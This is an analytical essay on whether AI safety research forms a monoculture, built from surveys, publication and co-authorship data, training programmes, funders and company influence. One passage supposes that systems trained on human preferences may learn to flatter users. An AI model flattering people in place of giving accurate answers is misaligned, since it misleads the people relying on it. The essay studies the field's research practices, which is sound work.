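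Comparisons between research areas are less reliable than the disagreement found within each area, because different people rated each one. In O'Brien and colleagues' ranking, predicting which abilities emerge as models grow came first, but only three people had rated its importance. Decision theory and embedded agency (how an agent should reason about a world it is part of), both subjects of MIRI's research, came 53rd and 59th of the 76 areas with enough answers to rank. About ten people rated each and on average thought them fairly important, at 3.7 and 3.55. Asking what $10 million could achieve in two years also favours work that produces quick results over long theoretical programmes.

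The missing answers also show who took part. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas because two or fewer people had rated their importance or tractability. Twenty of these were all the areas in the categories of fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, AI safety includes researchers in those subjects, so a survey with hardly any of them among its respondents will make the field look more uniform than it is.

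Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) had already found that people had very different impressions of where the alignment community stood when they published *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*. In it, they invited forum readers to answer questions that a panel of 14 researchers had already answered, and planned to compare the two sets of results.

Researchers can therefore share the belief that AI is dangerous and still disagree deeply about research. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, 52 of the 53 specialists found at least one direction both important and tractable, but they disagreed about whether some of the best-known directions were worth funding. Most of their agreement was about evaluations, which Berg and colleagues' respondents also put near the top. They may agree because evaluations are useful. But if researchers have collectively overestimated a method, it is more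 likely to be evaluations than verifiable architectures, which some of the people who know them best already strongly criticize.

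## What publication records show

Surveys of AI safety researchers depend on who volunteers. Publication records avoid that problem because anyone can look up what people have published, who their co-authors were and, often, who funded the work. But someone still has to decide which papers count as AI safety.

Publication counts differ greatly depending on whether they start from a research database or from the websites where the founders' readers gathered. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, a page in a public research database, credits American organisations with 11,829 articles on the subject from 2019 to 2024. That is 21 percent of the world's output, which implies a total of roughly 56,000. According to the Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the largest producers are Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. China's Tsinghua University comes fifth, and Oxford, where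 Bostrom worked, enters the top ten only in a count of highly cited articles.

### A map of the alignment literature in 2022

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, analysed 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site, and 707 papers from arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review. To find the field's subfields without defining them in advance, they used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts on similar subjects had similar lists.

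They then sorted the lists by k-means clustering. This method starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Kirchner and colleagues chose five groups and looked at which authors and words were common in each before naming it.

| Group | Subject | Texts | Share by the five most prolific authors |
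|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | 45% |
| Value alignment | Learning and respecting human preferences | 670 | 25% |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | 13% |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | 29% |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | 383 | 18% |

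The shares in the last column come from adding up the five authors' totals. They are upper limits, since a text by two of the five counts twice. The group sizes are also rough, because they add up to 3,201, more than the 2,845 texts in the analysis.

Work on foundations was the oldest and largest part of the field, and a few people wrote much of it. Stuart Armstrong had 154 texts in this area, Scott Garrabrant of MIRI had 95 and Abram Demski had 94. In tool alignment, nobody had more than 20. Theoretical work mostly appeared on the forum and applied work on arXiv. The charge that the field depended on a handful of people was therefore fair for theory in 2022, but much less so for experiments. Even for theory, these counts overstate the dependence, because somebody can write a forum post in an afternoon, while a paper may take months.

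Kirchner and colleagues warn that the choice of five groups was partly subjective, and that texts on similar subjects may use different methods. Their collection also depended on what they already knew. They had extended existing bibliographies by hand, and noticed that the number of arXiv papers seemed to collapse after 2019. To check, they trained a program to distinguish their 707 papers from other papers those 707 cited, and ran it on arXiv's AI section. It picked out 4,621 more papers, and including them removed the apparent collapse.

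Many of the added papers may not belong, because the program would score an alignment paper higher than a paper on another topic only about 75 percent of the time. It was also trained on the original collection, so it was likely to miss alignment work that used a different vocabulary. Still, the result suggests that a list compiled by people inside the field can leave out much relevant work.

### Who writes with whom

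Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to measure how much researchers in AI safety work with those in AI ethics, the study of present harms such as bias and loss of privacy. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 on either subject. They then drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together.

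The study's main measure is homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group. Homophily was 83.1 percent across the whole network. Of the links that involved a safety researcher, 73.5 percent were to another safety researcher. The equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2 percent.

The overall figure is higher than both of the others because a link between the groups lowers both groups' figures but counts only once in the total. In a network with two groups and 1,000 links, the three percentages would imply 469 links within safety, 362 within ethics and 169 between them. Safety's figure is 469 out of 638, or 73.5 percent, while the overall figure is 831 out of 1,000, or 83.1 percent.

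Of the 1,000 co-author links, 169 are between safety and ethics researchers, about a third of the number expected if the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to group. The links have 2,000 ends, of which 1,107 belong to safety researchers and 893 to ethics researchers. Joining the ends at random would produce about 494 links between the groups (2 × 0.5535 × 0.4465 × 1,000).

The real division is probably milder, because many people don't fit into either group. Roytburg and Miller labeled 51 percent of the authors in the network "mixed", meaning that their papers matched keywords from both subjects. But the three percentages match a network of only two groups to the decimal, with no links to a third. The calculation seems to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. If it left them out, the 83.1 percent describes only people who had kept to one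 subject.

The gap between safety and ethics is also smaller between papers than between people. When Roytburg and Miller linked papers that shared an author, homophily fell to 71.2 percent, so about 29 percent of links crossed between the two fields, compared with the 48 percent expected under random mixing. Someone who writes one paper in each field connects the two literatures even if their co-authors on those papers never work together.

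### How much depends on a few bridges

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection between the two groups is fragile. They looked at the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 5 percent of authors, about 230 people, were on 88.1 percent of these chains. (The abstract attributes the bridges to 5 percent of papers, but the results are for authors.)

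In many networks, a few well-connected people are on most of the shortest chains, much as most long flights pass through a few large airports. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the authors. The top 5 percent were then on 86.4 percent of the chains, so the division between safety and ethics accounts for less than two percentage points of the original figure. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the figure fell to 81.8 percent with the real labels and 77.5 percent with shuffled ones. The links between safety and ethics seem no more fragile than those between any two groups of the same size in this network.

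Distances between researchers show a similar pattern. Safety and ethics researchers were within five steps of each other in 16.9 percent of mixed pairs, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random. The figure was 23.6 percent for pairs of safety researchers and 15.0 percent for pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

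The labels are rough. They come from 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, some as general as "testing" and "transparency". On 225 papers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the keywords found 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but their false-positive rates were 41 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics. A language model then removed papers whose main topic was neither subject, and its decisions usually matched those of two human checkers. The keywords still determined each paper's label, so a study of bias that mentioned testing could count as mixed.

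Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly because nobody has reviewed them and partly to avoid counting papers twice. The 2025 proceedings of two major conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, were not yet available. Their data also exclude forum posts, which made up three-quarters of Kirchner's collection and are the part of the literature closest to the founders. The study is good evidence that safety and ethics researchers tend to work separately, but it provides little evidence about whether safety researchers think alike, because people who rarely write with outsiders can still disagree with one another.

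### The same topics for different reasons

Researchers who don't write together may still study the same things. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the content of 3,550 papers. The 1,770 ethics papers were the complete proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. No peer-reviewed conference deals only with AI safety, so they gathered the 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review, 35 organisations (including MIRI, Redwood Research and OpenAI) and individual researchers. Their safety sample is therefore probably closer to the founding community than Roytburg and Miller's.

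They listed 60 risks that ethics researchers study and 56 that safety researchers study. One author then read every title and abstract and gave each paper up to three categories from either list. An ethics paper with a category from the safety list counted as an overlap, as did a safety paper with one from the ethics list.

Researchers in both fields worried about systems that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, misuse, and data that change after training. Other subjects appeared almost entirely in one field. Safety papers dealt with AI systems that improve themselves or collude with one another, and with outsiders who tamper with the rewards an AI learns from. Ethics papers dealt with environmental inequality, software that manages workers, and the lack of any way to appeal automated decisions. Ethics researchers often involved affected people in their research,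 which safety researchers almost never did.

The two groups can study the same topics without sharing authors because they work on the same systems and run into the same problems. Anyone who tests a language model, for example, has to ask whether the answers were in its training data. But researchers usually find co-authors among their colleagues and students, or at conferences they already attend, and a shared interest alone doesn't bring them together.

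Ethics and safety researchers may also want different things from the same research. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, ethics researchers want explanations of AI decisions so that people can hold somebody accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers want explanations that help prevent the failure. Similarly, ethics researchers worry that a change in the data may make a fair system unfair, while safety researchers worry that it may stop a reliable system from working.

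Some separation could be useful because unconnected groups are less likely to make the same mistake. But someone has to compare their results. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers in one field may unknowingly reinvent ideas from the other.

They also found that the wording of the two literatures had become more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers had come to read more like ethics papers. The fields may be converging, but the researchers note that AI writing tools may simply be making everyone's prose more alike. The topic categories are also uncertain because they depend on one person's reading of abstracts.

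### Papers from outside the safety organisations

The clearest evidence about where new researchers come from is a 2026 forum post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. The post used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety, with separate categories for ethics and general reliability. Safety papers rose from 0.3 percent of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026.

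The researchers then searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. The list included the large AI companies, so a paper with an author from Google DeepMind or Anthropic counted as connected. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers were connected. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text they could retrieve were connected, or about 16 percent.

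Papers with a visible tie to the organisations on the list increased from 5 to 150, while papers without one increased from 4 to 804. Papers without a tie made up about 85 percent of the total increase.

Nine papers are a poor baseline, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. If the true rate in 2019 had been 16 percent, the probability of finding five or more connected papers out of nine would have been less than 1 percent. Combining all the earlier years gives a better baseline. About 600 of some 2,300 papers across the whole period had a connection, including roughly 450 of 1,350 from 2019 to 2025, or a third. The proportion then halved in 2026.

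The 2026 count covers only part of the year, because NeurIPS had not yet taken place. This affects the number of papers more than the proportion, unless NeurIPS attracts an unusual mix of authors. The study also estimates that it missed about 10 percent of connections, but correcting for this would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17 or 18 percent. The error could be larger if the study's list omitted many newer safety organisations.

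This is strong evidence against a monoculture of institutions, at least in conference research, but weaker evidence about shared reading or beliefs, since a doctoral student with no link to any safety organisation may have learned the subject entirely from papers by Christiano and his colleagues.

### New questions or more papers

Newcomers add less variety than their numbers suggest if they mostly work on questions that people in the field were already asking. The conference count roughly shows what safety papers are about, though it doesn't separate newcomers' papers from the rest. Of the 2,328 papers, 657 are about interpretability, 457 about alignment training, 298 about adversarial robustness and 286 about red-teaming (trying to provoke a system into misbehaving), which together make up 73 percent. Only 27 are about agent foundations, and 9 are about control, which aims to keep an AI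 system from doing harm even if it has the wrong goals.

Adversarial robustness is the best candidate for a safety question that came from outside the tradition of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. It concerns inputs altered to fool a system, such as a picture with small changes that make a program misidentify it. Machine-learning researchers could care about this without having read either writer. It was the largest safety topic at these conferences from 2020 to 2022, before interpretability overtook it.

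Alignment training looks more like further work on an existing idea. Much of it uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Christiano and other safety researchers helped develop the method in 2017. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history compiled in 2026, estimates that arXiv papers on the method rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, because it had become standard practice in machine learning. Many of those papers may be about improving products.

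*A genealogy of AI safety* also lists 323 events in the field's history, such as the founding of organisations and the publication of papers. Foundations and strategy fell from 67 percent of the events in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60 percent. The earlier period contains only nine events, and the author warns that the numbers partly reflect how thoroughly each period was searched. But Kirchner and colleagues also found that work on foundations came first.

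Conferences also influence which questions show up in these counts. Machine-learning reviewers are used to experiments and theorems, so a newcomer with an unusual philosophical argument would probably publish it elsewhere. The paper reporting the conference count acknowledges that much safety research appears only as preprints, reports and blog posts.

The data are public, so somebody could compare the topics of the 150 connected papers from 2026 with those of the other 804. If the topics were much the same, the newcomers would mainly be joining popular approaches, where each extra person may add little, as in Kitcher's model.

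### Shared assumptions about human values

Researchers with different employers and different topics can still take the same things for granted. In August 2026, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined what 94 papers on aligning AI with human values assumed those values to be. They started with four influential papers, collected 576 later ones that cited them, and kept those that dealt with values in more than a passing way. Two people scored each paper on a list of questions. They found that:

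- 79 percent of the papers neither defined nor described values.
- 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for values, usually by asking which of two answers somebody preferred.
- 87 percent used some form of utility maximization, in which a system tries to get the highest possible score on a single measure of how good an outcome is.
- 91 percent did not say which group of people's values they meant.

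The sample makes some of this agreement inevitable. All four starting papers are about training AI on human feedback or building assistants, and papers that cite them are likely to use similar methods. Smart and colleagues say the figure for utility maximization is unsurprising, because training on human feedback involves maximizing utility. The missing definitions are more informative, since researchers using this method could still explain what values are or whose values matter.

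The scoring was also less consistent than Smart and colleagues suggest. They report average agreement between scorers of around 85 percent, but the figures in their table average about 70 percent. Scorers agreed 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defined values, but only 51 percent of the time on whether it treated values as fixed or changing. The results for preferences and utility maximization are firmer because scorers agreed about 85 percent of the time on each.

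Even with these limits, the study describes a possible monoculture of methods that was little influenced by the founders' reading list. Smart and colleagues trace the methods' assumptions to economics, where researchers have long inferred what people want from what they choose. A mistake in those assumptions could affect many research groups at once. For example, if people tend to prefer flattering answers to accurate ones, any system trained on their preferences may learn to flatter, whoever builds it.

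Some researchers know that preferences are only a substitute for human values. Smart and colleagues quote one of their four starting papers, in which OpenAI researchers wrote that they had aligned a model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly the company's own labellers and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of human values.

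## How training, funding and meeting places select researchers

Student groups, training programmes, funders and employers help decide who enters AI safety research. Publication records show who has written about the subject, but not how those people entered the field or who tried to and failed. If each of these organisations prefers newcomers who resemble the people already there, the field can stay uniform even though nobody intends it.

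### A study of one community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied how the AI safety community sustains itself. They describe it as an epistemic community, meaning that its members share values and methods of producing knowledge. Its epistemic culture is the set of practices its members use to produce knowledge and decide what to accept. For example, chemists may accept a measurement after another laboratory repeats it, while people on a web forum may accept an argument if nobody there can refute it.

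Ahmed and colleagues looked at four areas where this happens: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these reinforce one another. In their opening example, a computer science student joins a *Superintelligence* reading group, follows forum debates about the future and takes a job building language models. The student spends evenings reading papers posted on the same forums, then realises that this community also influences governments and the press.

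In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast *Overthink*, Ahmed said her team began its research with the FTX Future Fund, the charity of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist. The fund closed after his company went bankrupt in 2022. The team found that people in AI safety had often studied computing, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and sometimes philosophy or physics. They had also read many of the same books, including *Superintelligence* and works by the effective altruist philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord.

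A study that starts from an effective altruist's charity is likely to find a lot of effective altruism. But the fund also paid people from outside the community, and people can evidently take the community's money or enjoy its company without sharing all its beliefs. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed said that some computer science professors used the fund's money to take a term off teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant. Other people told her, while wearing effective altruist merchandise, that they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas.

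Ahmed and colleagues' study can show how certain practices hold AI safety together and carry its ideas into companies and governments. They did not examine other communities, such as AI ethics, in depth, so the study can't show that AI safety is more uniform than other fields. Economists, for example, also read the same textbooks, attend the same conferences and hire one another's students. Ahmed went further in the title of a 2025 talk, which referred to "the Rise of Epistemic Monoculture", according to Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025). Supporting that title would require a similar study of another field.

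The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose contributors reviewed one another's work. Its editors told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had found many of the papers too negative or too general, and said they wanted to resist pressure on authors to be less critical. That pressure may be real, but critics who review one another's papers have the same weakness they see in AI safety, because they may all overlook the same mistake.

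### From a student group to a job

Shared reading can affect early on who stays in the field, because a student who finds *Superintelligence* unconvincing has less reason to return to the reading group. Recruiters may add to this selection. *Now What?*, a post about building the field, describes a common argument that newcomers can multiply their impact by bringing in two other people "like me". Newcomers may only mean equally committed people, but friends and classmates are the easiest to recruit.

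Online forums also select researchers. *From Paperclips to Bombs* gives survey figures for LessWrong, where 57 percent of members worked in computing, 67 percent were atheists and 64 percent favoured consequentialist ethics. LessWrong's moderators check every newcomer's first contribution by hand. The Alignment Forum is stricter. According to Transformer, authors must earn "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong, and a job in alignment is not enough. This rule probably keeps out many good researchers who have no interest in LessWrong. Screening may also be why both sites have the careful, quick discussions that Transformer says are rare in traditional venues.

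A student who wants to do research might then apply to MATS, the mentoring fellowship. *Applying to MATS* describes a general form that takes an hour or two, followed by reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews that vary by mentor. A coding test gives an unknown applicant a fair chance to impress. A reference may count for more if the mentor knows its author, which favours applicants who have already worked with someone in the field.

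In summer 2026, MATS replaced separate reviews by each mentor's group with a central review of applications. This could reduce the advantage of knowing a mentor. But about 100 mentors with different tastes might have chosen a more varied group than one set of reviewers will.

MATS fellows work mainly in Berkeley or London, with free housing and a shared office. Over 80 percent receive a funded extension of six to twelve months, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. MATS says that 75 percent of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI safety, though they might have found such jobs anyway, since people who apply usually want to work in the field. Alumni report that the friendships and contacts they made there mattered most to them years later.

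Personal connections also matter when researchers look for a job. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for his own team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. This preference makes sense for a small team with little time, and it doesn't require any dislike of outsiders.

Small preferences compound over several stages of selection. Suppose, as an invented example, that equal numbers of insiders and outsiders apply, and that at each of four stages an insider has a 60 percent chance of advancing and an outsider has a 50 percent chance. About 13 percent of the insiders and 6 percent of the outsiders get jobs, so about two-thirds of those hired are insiders. A real gap might be justified, because someone who knows the literature may do better research. A programme could measure the gap by recording how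 applicants from different backgrounds do at each stage, and could test whether it is justified by admitting some borderline applicants by lottery and comparing their later work.

### Funders and the growth of interpretability

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, remains one of the field's main funders. It gave more than $205 million between January 2024 and late 2025 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI, according to Transformer. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, and so paid for much of the criticism.

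These organisations are closely connected, according to Transformer. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Effective altruist donors also support MATS and other training programmes.

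Money may also influence meetings. Experts quoted in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) valued conferences that bring safety and ethics researchers together, but felt that safety researchers still dominated because "the safety groups have money and presence". One thought that AI safety researchers had not yet accepted studies of human participants as a necessary part of evaluating AI. These are a few people's impressions, but they suggest how funding could make some methods seem more normal than others.

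The clearest dispute about funders' tastes concerns mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Natural language processing (NLP) researchers complained that the field's new enthusiasts ignored mainstream academic venues and rediscovered existing methods. The academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that some NLP researchers had embraced the field too, because students needed advisers and funders needed people to give grants to.

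Another explanation is that the work itself attracted people. In a comment on the article at Transformer, someone who runs a training programme recalled a wave of interpretability teams joining AI Safety Camp in 2021, after OpenAI promoted striking articles on the subject. The organiser thought the research was cool at the time and supported the teams, but now thinks its leaders oversold it. Enthusiasm and funding probably reinforced each other. Nobody in the dispute compared researchers who depended on these grants with those who didn't, which could show how much the money mattered.

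The same week that Transformer published its article, Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of this research. A large employer could therefore change its mind about a popular method, whatever had made it popular.

### Why researchers avoid journals and conferences

The separation from universities came from both sides. David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

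Krueger had also asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in traditional machine-learning venues. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Training can teach them to write the papers. The first reason is more worrying, because researchers can't know in advance who outside their circle would spot their mistakes.

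Their lack of time is easier to defend. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time newer models have replaced the leading ones. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some have ChatGPT write their reviews. A quick discussion among experts on a forum may find more errors than a tired reviewer, but it is less likely to include someone who doubts the whole approach.

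Readers of the article disputed how insular the field still was. One replied that most MATS fellows publish at a main conference, and that the UK AI Security Institute had made a big effort to involve academics. Another called most of the criticism "a few years out of date", agreeing that programmes once recruited mainly among rationalists and effective altruists but saying that most now recruit elsewhere, for instance through LinkedIn advertisements. The growth in conference papers by authors with no visible tie to safety organisations supports this reply.

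The same reader doubted that universities would do better in a fair comparison. A more hostile commenter argued that academic grant committees permit only small, predictable steps, and that getting anything done depends on close groups. Transformer had already answered part of this by pointing out that peer review and years of training earn scientists public trust. People outside the field have to decide whether to believe its warnings, and most can't check the research.

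### How widely the field spreads its effort

A September 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated that about 620 people worked full time on technical AI safety at 68 organisations, and about 490 more on policy, advocacy and similar work. In 2022 its author had estimated about 300 and 100 respectively. The table totals the technical staff in the post's list by their organisation's main research area, leaving out three groups that the post marks as closed.

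| Main research area | Organisations | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, mostly experimental work | 15 | 210 |
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 14 | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 3 | 29 |
| Security of AI systems | 5 | 21 |
| Control | 2 | 11 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 |
| Nine other areas | 11 | 41 |

Only eight people worked at organisations devoted to agent foundations, the research MIRI had wanted to come first. Interpretability had about a fifth of the staff and evaluations about a sixth, so neither dominated. But some approaches had so few people that a resignation or lost grant could end them.

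The figures are rough. The post assigns each organisation to a single area, so it counts all 40 people at Anthropic under interpretability. It also lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40, which makes the top row 10 to 40 people too high. An academic who read the post objected that it missed many people at universities and at organisations that don't call their work AI safety. If so, the count best describes the close-knit part of the field, and even there people worked on quite different things.

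Recruitment has grown since then. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that MATS had supported 446 fellows in four years. In 2026 the programme moved to three cohorts a year. If each has about 120 fellows, it will take some 360 people a year, more than half the total number of technical staff in the 2025 count. A mistake in how MATS chooses people would therefore matter more than before. Its mentors come from many organisations, including government institutes and non-profits, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are prominent among them.

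### What AI companies allow people to see

The founders influenced researchers mainly through arguments, which anyone could read and reject, whereas AI companies control things researchers need, such as the newest models, computing power and high salaries. Krueger said that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models, although some employees have little more access than academics.

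Companies also decide what their staff may publish. An anonymous former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and mostly commented on how the work would look. Researchers who expected a refusal could decide not to start a project. In another account, a former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. These accounts concern one company, and its former employees may have had unusually bad experiences.

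If companies publish their safety results selectively, outsiders who rely on those results will make correlated errors, even if they are a varied group. Suppose a company runs 20 tests of a safety method and half go well. If it publishes all ten successes but only five of the failures, readers will think the method works two-thirds of the time. A logician, a psychologist and an economist who read those results will all overestimate the method's success rate. Publishing the other five failures would correct this, but recruiting people from more disciplines wouldn't.

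AI companies have probably overtaken Yudkowsky and Bostrom as an influence on researchers' methods and on the evidence available to them. The same isn't true of researchers' beliefs about catastrophe, since many prominent researchers still credit Yudkowsky's writing with their decision to join the field. The companies don't all favor the same research either. Google DeepMind, for example, has pulled back from interpretability. In the 2025 count, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta employed only about 90 of the 620 technical staff. They influence the others largely through the models and results they release.

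### The "Berkeley bubble"

An essay on LessWrong argues that the field's location also limits it, because the most influential people and organisations are in and around Berkeley, where almost everyone they meet is young, highly educated and on the political left. In a long online discussion about where to put a new headquarters, people considered walks, weather and ticks, but hardly anyone asked what kinds of people they would no longer meet.

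The author's main example is Yudkowsky's appearance on *EconTalk*, an economics podcast with many listeners who favor free markets. Such listeners distrust unaccountable central planners, and Yudkowsky could have described a superintelligent AI as one. The author thinks Yudkowsky instead gave much the same talk he would have given anywhere, and missed a chance to win allies among conservatives and classical liberals.

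People have good reasons to live near their colleagues and the AI companies, and the essay's author accepts that they can't all move. The essay also offers little evidence that being in Berkeley has led anyone to a false belief about AI. Its author agrees with Yudkowsky's main technical worries but complains about how he presents them.

Politics might still affect judgements about policy. In Berg and colleagues' survey, how much respondents valued liberty helped predict their support for a pause. But they differed widely on liberty, so even a group with few conservatives can disagree about the value that seems to matter most here.

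### Close colleagues and shared mistakes

*Transformer* warns that researchers and funders who live and work in the same few buildings may mistake groupthink for truth. Most of the evidence for this is about how closely they live and work together, but people who share a house, an employer and a funder can still disagree about nearly everything in their research, as the surveys found. One reader of *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, a summary of McLean's 17 interviews, suspected that some of the experts who criticised the community were criticising one another.

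Closeness can also help people find mistakes, because it is easier to tell a friend that an argument is wrong. But close colleagues can avoid the subject, as one participant in Garfinkel's question thread recalled.

Evidence about how researchers check their results is more relevant. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. With a sample this small, the true proportion of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28 percent.

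The pilot probably makes the field look worse than it is. A paper can't cite a replication done after it is published, so Navaie would also need to search later work. One person judged all ten papers, and the pilot includes no papers from other parts of machine learning for comparison. If the larger study confirms the result, it will mean that mistakes could last a long time in AI safety, but not that researchers' friendships caused them. Testing that would require replicating well-known results to see whether those accepted only within one circle fail more often than those already checked by unconnected groups.
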